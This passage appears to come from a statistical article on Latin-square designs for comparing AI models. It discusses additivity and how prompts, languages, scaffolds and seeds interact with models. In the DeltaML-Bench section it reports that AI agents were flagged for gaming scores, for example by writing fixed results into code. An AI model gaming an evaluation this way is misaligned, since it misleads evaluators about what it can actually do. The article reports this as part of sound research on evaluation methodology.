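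More test questions reduce only the first term, but larger squares reduce the others. When the interaction is the same for all models and has standard deviation $\sigma$, it adds an error to the gap with a standard deviation of $1.22\sigma$ in a 3 by 3 square, $0.94\sigma$ in a 4 by 4 and $0.79\sigma$ in a 5 by 5. Running every combination removes this error.

The last column of the table shows that the error estimate from a single small square can be far off. In the six squares that give the right answer, the whole interaction goes into the residual. The residual mean square is then 48, equal to the models' mean square, so the tester would dismiss a correct estimate as noise. In the other six squares the residual is zero, so the tester would have complete confidence in a wrong estimate. Averaged over all twelve squares, though, the error estimate is right. The average residual mean square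 is 24, which implies a variance of 2 × 24 / 3 = 16 for the difference between two models, the same as the true variance. This is the kind of validity Fisher wanted from randomisation.

Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, proves a similar result for factors with two levels. Two models, two prompts and two languages make eight combinations, and a balanced half of them takes four runs. Suppose the true gap between the models is 4 points and the prompt-by-language interaction, measured in the same way, is 3. One half then gives an estimate of 7 and the other gives 1. A tester who picks a half at random gets the true gap of 4 on average, but the aliased interaction adds its square, 9, to the variance of the estimate.

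The usual variance estimate in Chen's analysis comes from the spread of results within each run, and it doesn't account for those 9 units. Adding more questions would shrink the tester's confidence interval around 7 or around 1.

### The argument between Neyman and Fisher

Statisticians first argued over these effects in March 1935, when Jerzy Neyman read a paper on agricultural experiments to a section of the Royal Statistical Society in London. His equations allowed each treatment's effect to vary from plot to plot. He concluded that the usual test was sound for randomised blocks but that in Latin squares it tended "to discover differentiation when it does not exist". He added that the problem was probably too small to matter in practice.

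Fisher opened the discussion by saying he had hoped for a paper "on a subject with which the author was fully acquainted", and he accused Neyman of misunderstanding what the test was for. According to *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996), most of those present seem to have sided with Fisher. The two men never repaired their relationship.

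Fisher and Neyman were testing different hypotheses. Under Fisher's null hypothesis, the treatments have no effect on any plot, so all models would get the same score under each condition. Under Neyman's, the treatments have the same average over the whole field but may differ from plot to plot. Suppose A scores 73, 70 and 67 on the three prompts and B scores 67, 70 and 73. Neyman's hypothesis is true for these two models because both average 70, but Fisher's is false because their scores differ on the first and third prompts.

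If scores are additive, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because a constant gap that averages zero must be zero under every condition. They differ when models interact with conditions. Neyman's hypothesis is closer to what most AI testers ask, because two model versions will almost never score identically under every condition, although the average may not be worth knowing.

The test compares the treatment mean square with the residual mean square. Under the additive model in *Row-Column Designs*, the two have the same expected value if the treatments are equally good. Neyman argued that without additivity, the treatment mean square would be larger on average than the residual mean square, even if the treatments were equally good.

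Sabbaghi and Rubin found that Neyman's algebra was wrong because he had left out the interactions of treatments with rows and with columns when he calculated the expected residual. Fisher was the only person at the meeting to point to a faulty equation, but he did not say what was missing. P. V. Sukhatme, a student of Neyman's, supported Neyman with two simulated examples, but neither contained the missing interactions, so they could not have exposed the mistake.

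Contrary to Neyman, Martin Wilk and Oscar Kempthorne found in 1957 that the residual is usually too large, which makes the test miss real differences. This happens in the model-by-prompt example, where the residual mean square is 9 even though the estimated gap has no error.

Sabbaghi and Rubin showed that it can go in either direction. When the treatments have equal averages, their formulas reduce to

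$$E(\text{residual}) - E(\text{treatments}) = \frac{\sum(\rho\tau)_{ik}^2 + \sum(\gamma\tau)_{jk}^2}{(t-1)^2} - \frac{\sum(\rho\gamma\tau)_{ijk}^2}{t(t-1)^3},$$

where $E$ stands for the expected mean square and each sum covers all values of its subscripts. Interactions of the model with a prompt or a language make the residual too large. Three-way interactions make it too small. Prompt-by-language interactions do neither, because they add equally to both sides on average.

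They illustrate this with two 3 by 3 fields in which all three treatments have the same average yield. For each field, the table gives the expected mean squares, the two terms of the formula above, and the largest ratio that any of the twelve possible squares would produce.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Expected residual mean square | 252.07 | 4.96 |
| Expected treatment mean square | 172.38 | 6.77 |
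| Excess from interactions with rows and columns | 142.5 | 2.4 |
| Reduction from three-way interactions | 62.8 | 4.2 |
| Largest ratio in any of the 12 squares | 3.6 | 6.25 |

The residual is too large on average in the first field, as Wilk and Kempthorne expected, and too small in the second, as Neyman feared. Even in the second field, the test never gives a false positive, because the largest ratio is 6.25 and the threshold is 19.

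Expected mean squares are therefore a poor guide to how often the test goes wrong. Sabbaghi and Rubin give the example of a 4 by 4 field where two plots, in different rows and columns, yield 1 and the other 14 yield 0, whichever treatment they receive. Both null hypotheses are true and the two expected mean squares are equal. The ratio is 3 if the two productive plots receive the same treatment and 0.5 if they don't. Both values are below the threshold of 4.76, so the test never rejects, although it is meant to reject 5 percent of the time.

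In the prompt-by-language example, the test instead rejects too often. If A, B and C were identical, six of the twelve squares would still show differences between them with a residual of zero, so the test would reject half the time. The expected mean squares are again equal, at 24 each. Both examples are extreme because they contain no noise, but they show that balance and shuffling do not guarantee the nominal error rate in a small square.

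Sabbaghi and Rubin suggest running Fisher's randomisation test directly instead of using the standard threshold. The tester assumes the models are identical, keeps the scores fixed and recalculates the ratio for every square the draw could have produced. This gives the correct error rate under Fisher's hypothesis, but it needs more than three models. Swapping the models' names does not change the ratio, so the twelve 3 by 3 squares give at most two different values, and the smallest possible p-value is one half. The 576 squares of size 4 give up to 24 values and a smallest p-value of about 4 percent.

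### Bailey's defence of additivity

Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, argues that later writers have misread Fisher. In her view, he usually assumed *unit-treatment additivity*, which means that the result on plot $i$ under treatment $t$ is

$$Y_i(t) = \tau_t + Z_i,$$

where $\tau_t$ depends only on the treatment and $Z_i$ only on the plot. She cites a 1958 paper by David Cox, which argued that Neyman's side had addressed the wrong question and that Fisher was right to say the Latin square is unbiased.

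This assumption is weaker than the additivity in the usual Latin-square equation. In an AI test, a "plot" is a combination of prompt and language, and $Z_i$ can take any value for each combination. The prompt-by-language example therefore satisfies Fisher's assumption, although a single square can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap. Every square gives the exact average gap in the model-by-prompt example, which violates the assumption.

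Bailey's main argument is that results cannot be extrapolated without additivity. In 40 years of designing experiments, she writes, the plots, animals or people were never a random sample from a fixed population. Researchers used what was convenient and hoped that the results would apply elsewhere. If C leads A by 2 points on one prompt and 14 on another, its average lead of 8 over three hand-picked prompts is little help in predicting its lead on a fourth.

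That is a good reason to want additivity, but it is not evidence that AI models satisfy it. Testers who draw prompts at random from a defined population can also extrapolate to that population without additivity.

Bailey adds that the results must be on a scale that makes additivity plausible. Percentages of correct answers often fail this condition near 100 percent. Suppose a better prompt doubles every model's odds of answering correctly. A model that scored 50 percent rises to 67, while one that scored 90 percent rises only to 95. This is a large interaction in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale the prompt has the same effect on both models.

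Kempthorne recommended looking for a scale on which the interaction disappears, although he admitted that a farmer would struggle to use a result about the square root of the number of corn borers. A change of scale can remove an interaction only if the models keep the same order under every condition. If model A beats model C on one prompt and loses to it on another, the difference between them changes sign on any scale that keeps scores in the same order.

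## How strongly prompts and languages interact with models

Testers can find out how far AI models satisfy additivity only by measuring it. Interactions between models and prompts limit how far a Latin square's result generalizes to other prompts, and interactions between prompts and languages can bias the estimated gap between models.

Many studies show that scores change with the prompt, but that alone is not evidence of an interaction. Researchers have to run several models on the same prompts and check whether the gaps between the models' scores change. Some published analyses of variance can't show this because they split the variation for each model separately. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that altering the prompt accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) similarly separates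 a model's variation between languages from its variation within each one.

### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models graded 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts, using 58 versions of the same request. Some versions replaced "score" with "rate" or "grade", some mentioned that the model would see only a title and abstract, and some allowed fractional grades. The study measured each prompt's quality by the rank correlation between the model's grades and a human expert's.

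If prompt effects were additive and free of noise, the prompts that worked best for one model would work best for all, and the correlation in prompt quality between any two models would be 1. Across the 15 pairs of models, the actual correlations average 0.14 and range from −0.68 (Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1-mini) to 0.52 (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3). If the variance due to prompts were the same for every model, the average correlation would equal the main effect's share of that variance, and the interaction would be about six times as large as the main effect.

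This estimate is rough. Changing the prompt affected Llama 4 Scout's results (0.03 to 0.40) far more than DeepSeek R1's (0.19 to 0.26). Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, but it can't explain a strongly negative one. Gemma did worse when the prompt mentioned the title and abstract, while GPT-4.1-mini's best prompt included that phrase. But the 58 prompts fall into fewer than 20 families, so a few such phrases may explain much of the pattern.

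Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, kept the wording fixed and changed the structure of the task. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs, three times each. The designs varied whether the model gave the two labels together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Grouping six tweets into one prompt cuts the cost by about 76 percent. The table shows how grouping changed the percentage of tweets that each model labelled.

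| Model | Change in hate speech labels (points) | Change in offensive language labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.3 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 | −5.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −2.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Llama 4 | −0.8 | −5.9 |
| Average | +1.8 | −5.9 |

The average in each column is the main effect of grouping, and each model's difference from that average is the interaction. For hate speech, the mean of the seven squared changes is 35.1. The square of the average change accounts for 3.4 of that, so about 90 percent is interaction. For offensive language, interaction accounts for 53 percent, or 35 percent without Llama 3.1 8B, which often gave different labels when it repeated the same task. Nearly all of the effect for hate speech is still interaction when that model is dropped.

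GPT-4o-mini labelled about 43 percent of tweets as hate speech and Mistral Large 3 about 24 percent when tweets were shown one at a time, with separate questions and no request for confidence. The changes in the table reduce that gap from 19 points to 7. These figures don't measure accuracy. Reiter and colleagues also estimated the interaction between models and all 12 designs, but they report it combined with the main effect of design.

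Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original prompts and 15 altered versions. Their analysis doesn't separate out the interaction between model and prompt, but their published averages make this possible. The table covers five of the alterations and shows gains as negative losses.

| Change to the prompt | Average loss (points) | Range across models | Standard deviation across models |
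|---|---|---|---|
| Removing common short words | 6.3 | 4.6 to 8.3 | 1.2 |
| Adding typos | 7.9 | 4.3 to 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Rephrasing the sentence structure | 0.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Adding a persona | 3.4 | 0.1 to 14.8 | 5.0 |
| Adding quotation marks at both ends | 8.7 | 0.8 to 21.6 | 7.2 |

Typos and missing words have large effects, but the effects are close to additive, so blocking works well for them. Quotation marks lowered scores about as much on average, but GPT-5 lost less than a point while Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 22.

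An analysis of variance on all 16 versions and eight models gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the main effect of prompts and 2.8 for the model-by-prompt interaction. The interaction figure includes some random noise, and it falls to 2.3 without Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier example of sampling error assumed an interaction of 2 points, which meant that a test with a single prompt could not measure the gap between two models with a standard error below 2.8 points. With an interaction of 2.8, that minimum rises to 4. However, Romanou and colleagues chose alterations that might cause trouble, so prompts that a careful tester would write probably differ less.

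### Studies where models kept their order

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used the PromptEval data, which cover 15 models, 100 prompt templates and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They took 100 questions per subject and calculated the score gap between each pair of models under each prompt. The prompts' main effects cancel out of these gaps, so the gaps vary across prompts only because of interaction and noise.

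Neuhof and Benjamini could rank the models with little uncertainty when they treated the prompts as a sample, even when they used only 57 prompts to match the number of subjects. The rankings were much less certain when they treated the subjects as a sample, and three models could have been fourth. A model could be clearly the best at one subject but not at another.

Averaging over 100 prompts makes the ranking look firmer than it would in an ordinary test. With four prompts, the standard error from prompts would be five times as large. The comparison between prompts and subjects is also slightly uneven, because each subject's gap comes from 100 questions and each prompt's gap from 5,700. Within single subjects, which had 100 questions and 100 prompts, the questions still caused more uncertainty.

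*Knowledge without Wisdom* reports a small interaction between model and prompt. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven tasks, using a few prompting strategies. The outcome was the squared difference between a model's standardised rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The main effect of the prompt and the model-by-prompt interaction each accounted for 2 percent of the variation. The estimate for the main effect is very uncertain because there were so few strategies, with a 95 percent interval of 0 to 58 percent. The interval for the interaction is only 0 to 4 percent.

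The interaction's share is only 2 percent because most of the variation comes from transcripts, tasks and noise. The main effect of the model was only 7 percent, so in standard deviations the interaction was about half as large as the differences between models (√(2/7) ≈ 0.53). A three-way interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounted for a further 14 percent, but it matters less for an overall comparison because it shrinks as the number of transcripts grows.

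| Study | Models | Prompt versions | Model-by-prompt interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* | 6 | 58 | No variance estimate, but correlations between models show it |
| Reiter and colleagues | 7 | 12 task designs | Estimated, but reported together with the main effect |
| Romanou and colleagues | 8 | 16 | Not separated, but the published averages allow it |
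| Neuhof and Benjamini | 15 | 100 | Isolated by using gaps between models |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom* | 16 | A few strategies | Separated, about 2 percent of variation |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about rankings, and how much an interaction changes those depends on how close the models' scores are. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 2.8 points for each model, so that the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 4 points across prompts. If the variation is normal, a model that leads by 10 points on average will lose on fewer than 1 percent of prompts, while one that leads by 2 points will lose on about 31 percent. The same interaction can therefore leave one leaderboard almost unchanged and reorder another. *Brittlebench* found that a single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases,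 but several of those models had similar scores, so some of the swaps needed only a small interaction or a little noise.

The type of change matters too. Showing a model six tweets at once instead of one changes the task, whereas a paraphrase should leave it unchanged. In Romanou and colleagues' data, three kinds of paraphrase lowered average accuracy by less than a point, but even their effects were not additive, because they differed between models. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained between 1.8 and 3.2. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the language more standard and therefore easier. That could explain the gains but not GPT-5's losses.

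Tasks without an answer key may leave more room for interactions. A model that grades articles or labels hate speech has to choose a threshold, and a small change in the prompt can move it. Knowledge questions in a fixed format leave less to interpret. But results can also be unstable on tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 65 percent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54 percent with the original prompts. Adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Qwen's average to 20 percent, but Llama's only to 49 percent.

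Some apparent interactions come from the software that reads the answers. Romanou and colleagues counted only answers that the model put inside a particular tag. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33 to 11 percent, well below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that was only confused should do no worse than guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. The MMLU prompt that Messing excluded, which left many answers cut off, shows how large such effects can be.

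The article-grading study had a similar weakness. It limited Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini to 10 tokens of output and Llama 4 Scout to 100, and set no limit for the other three models. The models other than Gemma also needed their own programs to extract the grades. With some prompts, Gemma began writing a review instead of giving a grade, and the study counted the grade as missing. Testers who record unreadable answers separately from wrong ones can see how much of an interaction comes from the unreadable ones.

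### Languages that suit some models

Models differ much less in which languages are hard for them than in which prompts work well. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks that together cover 63 languages. It compared the models' rankings of the languages using Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75. For seven models, a W of 0.75 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.71 between pairs of models. The corresponding figure for prompts in the grading study was 0.14, though that study used a different kind of correlation.

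One likely reason is that developers train their models on similar text, which is scarce in the same languages. Average scores rose from 0.42 in the languages with the least data and other resources to 0.70 in those with the most. Benchmark interacted with model far more strongly than language did. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between benchmark and model accounted for 46 percent of the variation, more than the main effect of the model. This agrees with Neuhof and Benjamini's finding about subjects.

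The same languages can be hard for different models but reduce their accuracy by different amounts. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 *decision models*, language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer, on the same questions in 14 languages. Most were built on one of three base models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.5. These three groups had nearly equal average accuracy in English, between 88.7 and 89.2 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost relative to English.

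| Base model | English | Tamil | Swahili | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 8.23 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 4.57 |
| Mean | 0 | 8.00 | 8.07 | 5.36 |

Tamil and Swahili are equally hard on average, but not for any one group. With the formula used earlier for prompts, the interaction for Qwen3.8 in Tamil is

$$15.4 - 8.23 - 8.00 + 5.36 \approx 4.5,$$

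so the group loses 4.5 points more there than additivity predicts. Squaring the nine interactions and adding them gives 50.2. The language means differ from the overall mean by 5.36, 2.64 and 2.71, so the sum of squares for languages is

$$3 \times (5.36^2 + 2.64^2 + 2.71^2) \approx 129.1.$$

The same calculation for the base models gives 39.8. Languages therefore account for 59 percent of the variation in this small table, base models for 18 percent and the interaction for 23 percent.

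Across all 25 models and the 13 languages other than English, Du and colleagues attribute 60 percent of the variation in losses to language, 30 percent to the interaction between language and base model, and 4 percent to the main effect of the base model. Differences between models with the same base account for 3 percent. The losses are measured relative to English, so a model that is better in every language doesn't add to the variation.

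The interaction is concentrated in a few languages. In nine of the 13, the average losses for the three base models differed by at most 1.1 points, so a tester who uses only German, Spanish and French can treat language as nearly additive for these models. In Tamil, all eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Gemma and Qwen3.8 were tied in English but 11.4 points apart in Tamil.

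Further training can change this pattern, so an interaction measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points in Tamil, but the two published models built on it lost an average of 4.6. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.8 themselves, and it lost 19.6 points in Tamil after training on English alone and 14.4 after training on 13 languages that included Tamil.

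### When the translation changes too

A test in Tamil measures the model's Tamil together with the quality of the translation. Most of Du and colleagues' non-English questions were human translations or originals, but language models had translated about a fifth. Average accuracy was 4.1 points below English on the human versions and 0.6 points below on the language models' translations. To control for differences in tasks and languages between the two sets, the researchers had all 25 models answer the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation.

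| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The language model's translation gave higher accuracy in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. It removed about three quarters of the apparent language gap on Belebele and three fifths on XNLI. Du and colleagues think machine translations stay closer to the English source, which would make them easier for these models. The experiment used one translating model and two benchmarks, so other translators might have a different effect.

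If a tester mixes translation methods, a difference between the methods looks like a difference between languages. On safety questions, the models lost 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, although Tamil was generally at least as hard for them. People had translated the Swahili toxicity questions, and a language model the Tamil ones. Mixing methods makes the language effects unreliable, but it doesn't bias a balanced comparison of models if the translation helps all of them equally. It could bias the comparison if the translating model is related to one of the models under test and its style suits that model best.

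Du and colleagues' comparison is also evidence that wording and language interact. On Belebele, accuracy was 3.6 points higher on average with the language model's translation than with the human one, but 9.1 points higher in Tamil. So if prompts 1 and 2 in a Latin square came from different translators, the accuracy gap between them could be much larger in Tamil than in the other languages. An interaction like this can bias the square's comparison of models.

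Instructions can also lack an exact equivalent in another language. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models for the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. In the English prompt, "a sottle" appeared in the garden yesterday and another one today, and the model has to say what there are two of now. A Spanish version has to use *un* or *una*, which reveals the invented word's gender, a clue that the English version doesn't contain.

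The words couldn't be translated, so Pantelidou and colleagues made a separate list for each language by changing the first consonant of real words. Accuracy was higher in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, but a difference like this could come from the language, the word list or the wording of the prompt. They gave the same test to 40 native speakers of each language, which provides a check on whether one list was harder than another. Most multilingual benchmarks would need a similar check before testers could treat a translated template as the same prompt.

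Some sets of templates carry over well between languages. PILAPS, the benchmark described earlier, found no detectable interaction between prompt and language, but it covered only two languages. An interaction is more likely with many languages or with templates that depend on details of English grammar.

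## Whether scaffolds and seeds can serve as blocks

Scaffolds and seeds make good blocks only if each one raises or lowers every model's score by a similar amount. Some sets of scaffolds come close to this, but seeds rarely do, because running two models with the same seed usually gives them no random variation in common.

### Thirty-two scaffolds on two models

Liu built scaffolds from five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component adds instructions to the prompt. The reflection instructions, for instance, tell the model to check after every step whether it is closer to an answer. Liu ran all 32 subsets of the components with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. The scores below measure how closely the words of the model's answers match those of the correct answers,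 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Scaffold | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Lead of 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 28.4 | 36.9 | 8.5 |
| Tools and reflection | 21.2 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 27.1 | 44.1 | 17.0 |
| All five components | 21.0 | 37.2 | 16.2 |
| Average of the 16 with tools | 20.4 | 40.2 | 19.8 |
| Average of the 16 without tools | 4.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

The best scaffold changed with the model. Tools alone ranked first for the 8B model but 15th for the 70B model. The 70B model did best with tools and reflection, with or without structured reasoning. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 7.2 points and raised the 70B model's by 7.2, a difference of 14.4 points.

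That figure looks much less reliable when the other scaffolds are included. Averaged over all eight combinations of planning, memory and structured reasoning, adding reflection to a scaffold with tools raised the 8B model's score by 0.8 points and the 70B model's by 2.3, a difference of only 1.5. When Liu repeated some of the 8B runs with ten seeds, the loss from adding reflection to tools also shrank to 4.0 points, and the difference between tools alone and all five components had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points across seeds. The 70B model ran with only one seed, so its best scaffold is uncertain.

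The interaction with tools is much clearer. The 70B model leads by an average of 19.8 points with tools and 4.4 without them. Part of this difference is a floor effect, because the tools component includes the command for submitting an answer, and both models score close to zero without it. A balanced plan that mixed the two kinds of scaffold would give an average lead of about 12 points, which is accurate for that mixture but describes neither kind well.

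A model with main effects alone explains 91.6 percent of the variation in the 8B scores, so Liu concludes that the components' effects are mainly additive. But tools account for about 86 of those percentage points, and the other four main effects add up to 5.5, less than the 8.4 percent left for interactions and noise. Additivity is therefore a good approximation for deciding whether to include tools, but a weak one for choosing among scaffolds that all have them.

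Scaffolds may also interact with prompt wording, and this kind of interaction can bias a Latin square's comparison of models. Liu wrote the component instructions in three ways and ranked six scaffolds under each version. The scaffold with only tools beat the one with the full set of components in all three versions, but the rank correlations between versions were only 0.14 to 0.49. Some of that disagreement must be chance, since there were only six scaffolds and the scores were noisy.

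The best scaffold depends on the task as well as on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, tools alone and all five components scored within 0.2 points of each other. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the 8B model did best with tools, reasoning and reflection combined, solving 43 percent of the problems, compared with 22 percent with tools alone.

### When the scaffold decides which model wins

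A much larger experiment found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds on Corral, a set of simulated research tasks in eight areas of science. They fitted a statistical model to predict success across more than 25,000 runs. Reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate diagnostic questions, accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, the scope of the task for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

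Both scaffolds were simple loops in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and continues, so the experiment covers only a narrow range of scaffolds. A small average effect also does not rule out an interaction between scaffold and model, because a scaffold that added 10 points for one model and took 10 from another would have an average effect of zero.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) compared two scaffolds that differ much more. Modular is a standard loop with tools. ARG, which the team built, explores several solutions in parallel, and when one fails, it goes back and analyses the failure. In each of 48 tasks, the model had to improve on the published result of a machine-learning paper, starting from the paper's code. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded when each task had either four runs of up to 6 hours or two of up to 12 hours.

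| | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

In a 2 by 2 table, the interaction is the difference between the two models' gains from the better scaffold. For the 6-hour runs it is

$$(33.9 - 9.4) - (30.2 - 24.5) = 24.5 - 5.7 = 18.8.$$

For the 12-hour runs, the interaction is 33.4 − (−3.1) = 36.5 points. The second term is negative because ARG lowered Claude's success rate. The standard errors would be about 6 and 9 points if all runs were independent. These figures are rough because repeated runs of one task are not independent, but interactions this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

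Which model scored higher also depended on the scaffold, so no change of scale would remove the interaction. In the 6-hour runs, Claude led by 15.1 points with Modular, and GPT-5 led by 3.7 points with ARG. In the 12-hour runs, the interaction accounts for about half of the variation among the four success rates, more than the scaffold (34 percent) or the model (18 percent).

The two models used the same software very differently. With ARG and a 12-hour limit, GPT-5 worked for an average of 3.4 hours and Claude for 0.8, so the longer limit made little difference to Claude. With Modular and a 6-hour limit, the team's checks flagged 33 percent of Claude's runs and 11 percent of GPT-5's for gaming the score, for example by writing a fixed result into the code. They flagged no runs with ARG. Because the checks can set a run's score to zero, some of the interaction may come from differences in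 cheating rather than skill.

In Moukpe and colleagues' data, each model runs with each scaffold equally often. This balance makes the average gap between the models correct for those two scaffolds, with Claude leading by 5.7 points in the 6-hour runs. But the lead depends on the mix of scaffolds, and the two models would tie if a tester used four scaffolds that behaved like ARG for every one that behaved like Modular.

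The size of this problem depends on which scaffolds a test includes. Corral's two scaffolds were similar, and the choice between them hardly mattered. Messing compared six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the interaction was large enough to make the order of closely ranked models uncertain. The interaction between Modular and ARG is large enough to reverse a clear lead.

### A scaffold built for one company's models

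ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a company built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

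*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, but only with the adapter. With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in two posts in November 2026.

| | Standard harness | Adapter for the company's own models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
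| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | $x$ |

Without a matching score $x$ for Fable, a tester cannot estimate the interaction, which is

$$(100 - 70.3) - (x - 79) = 108.7 - x.$$

If Fable gained nothing from its own adapter, the interaction would be 29.7 points and Astra would lead by 21. If Fable also reached 100, the models would tie, and the interaction would still be 8.7 points, but only because Fable starts closer to the ceiling.

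Running Fable with Astra's adapter would not settle the matter, because the adapter stores reasoning in a form that OpenAI's system produces and has nothing to store for a Claude model. A Latin square that included the adapter as a scaffold would have an empty cell and no longer be balanced.

A tester could instead define one level as "the company's own scaffold", but that level would mean different software for each model. Suppose it is one of four levels in a square, and the adapters add 29.7 points to Astra's score and 10 to Fable's. The 19.7-point difference affects one run in four, so it would add 4.9 points to Astra's average lead, and the tester could not separate this from a difference between the models. That may be acceptable if the comparison is meant to cover each model in its own best set-up.

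The adapter also changes the effect of other settings. ARC Prize ran an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which are shown below.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the adapter, so these two nuisance factors interact. Suppose a tester gives two identical copies of GPT-6 Astra different names and compares them in a 2 by 2 square. One copy runs at low effort with the Standard harness and at maximum effort with the adapter, and averages 58.1. The other runs with the other two combinations and averages 80.4. The square would show a 22-point difference between the copies, even though they are the same model.

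OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. But models can also get high scores with a scaffold their own company didn't build. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one that works with both companies' models. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent with this scaffold and 13 percent with the official one. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99 percent with it.

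Such a scaffold is a better candidate for a block, because both companies' models can run in it. But these scores don't make a clean comparison, because the team reran games that scored below 80, using Fable 5 on the Claude side and a higher effort setting for GPT-5.6, and kept the better result for each game.

### Seed 7 is a different disturbance for each model

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software chooses one using random numbers determined by the seed. The same seed can produce the same numbers every time, but their effect depends on the model. A number that leads to "yes" for one model may lead to "perhaps" for another, and the two answers then continue from different text. Models from different companies also divide text into different tokens and run in different software. If a seed happens to give model A a good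 answer, that is therefore no sign that it will do the same for model B.

In the equation for a Latin square, a prompt has an effect $\rho_i$ that appears in every model's score. A seed has no such term, because its contribution is part of the random error $\varepsilon$, which takes a new value for each run. The average scores for seed 7 and seed 8 therefore differ only by chance. If a tester adds seed to the square as another factor, its expected mean square is the same as that of the error.

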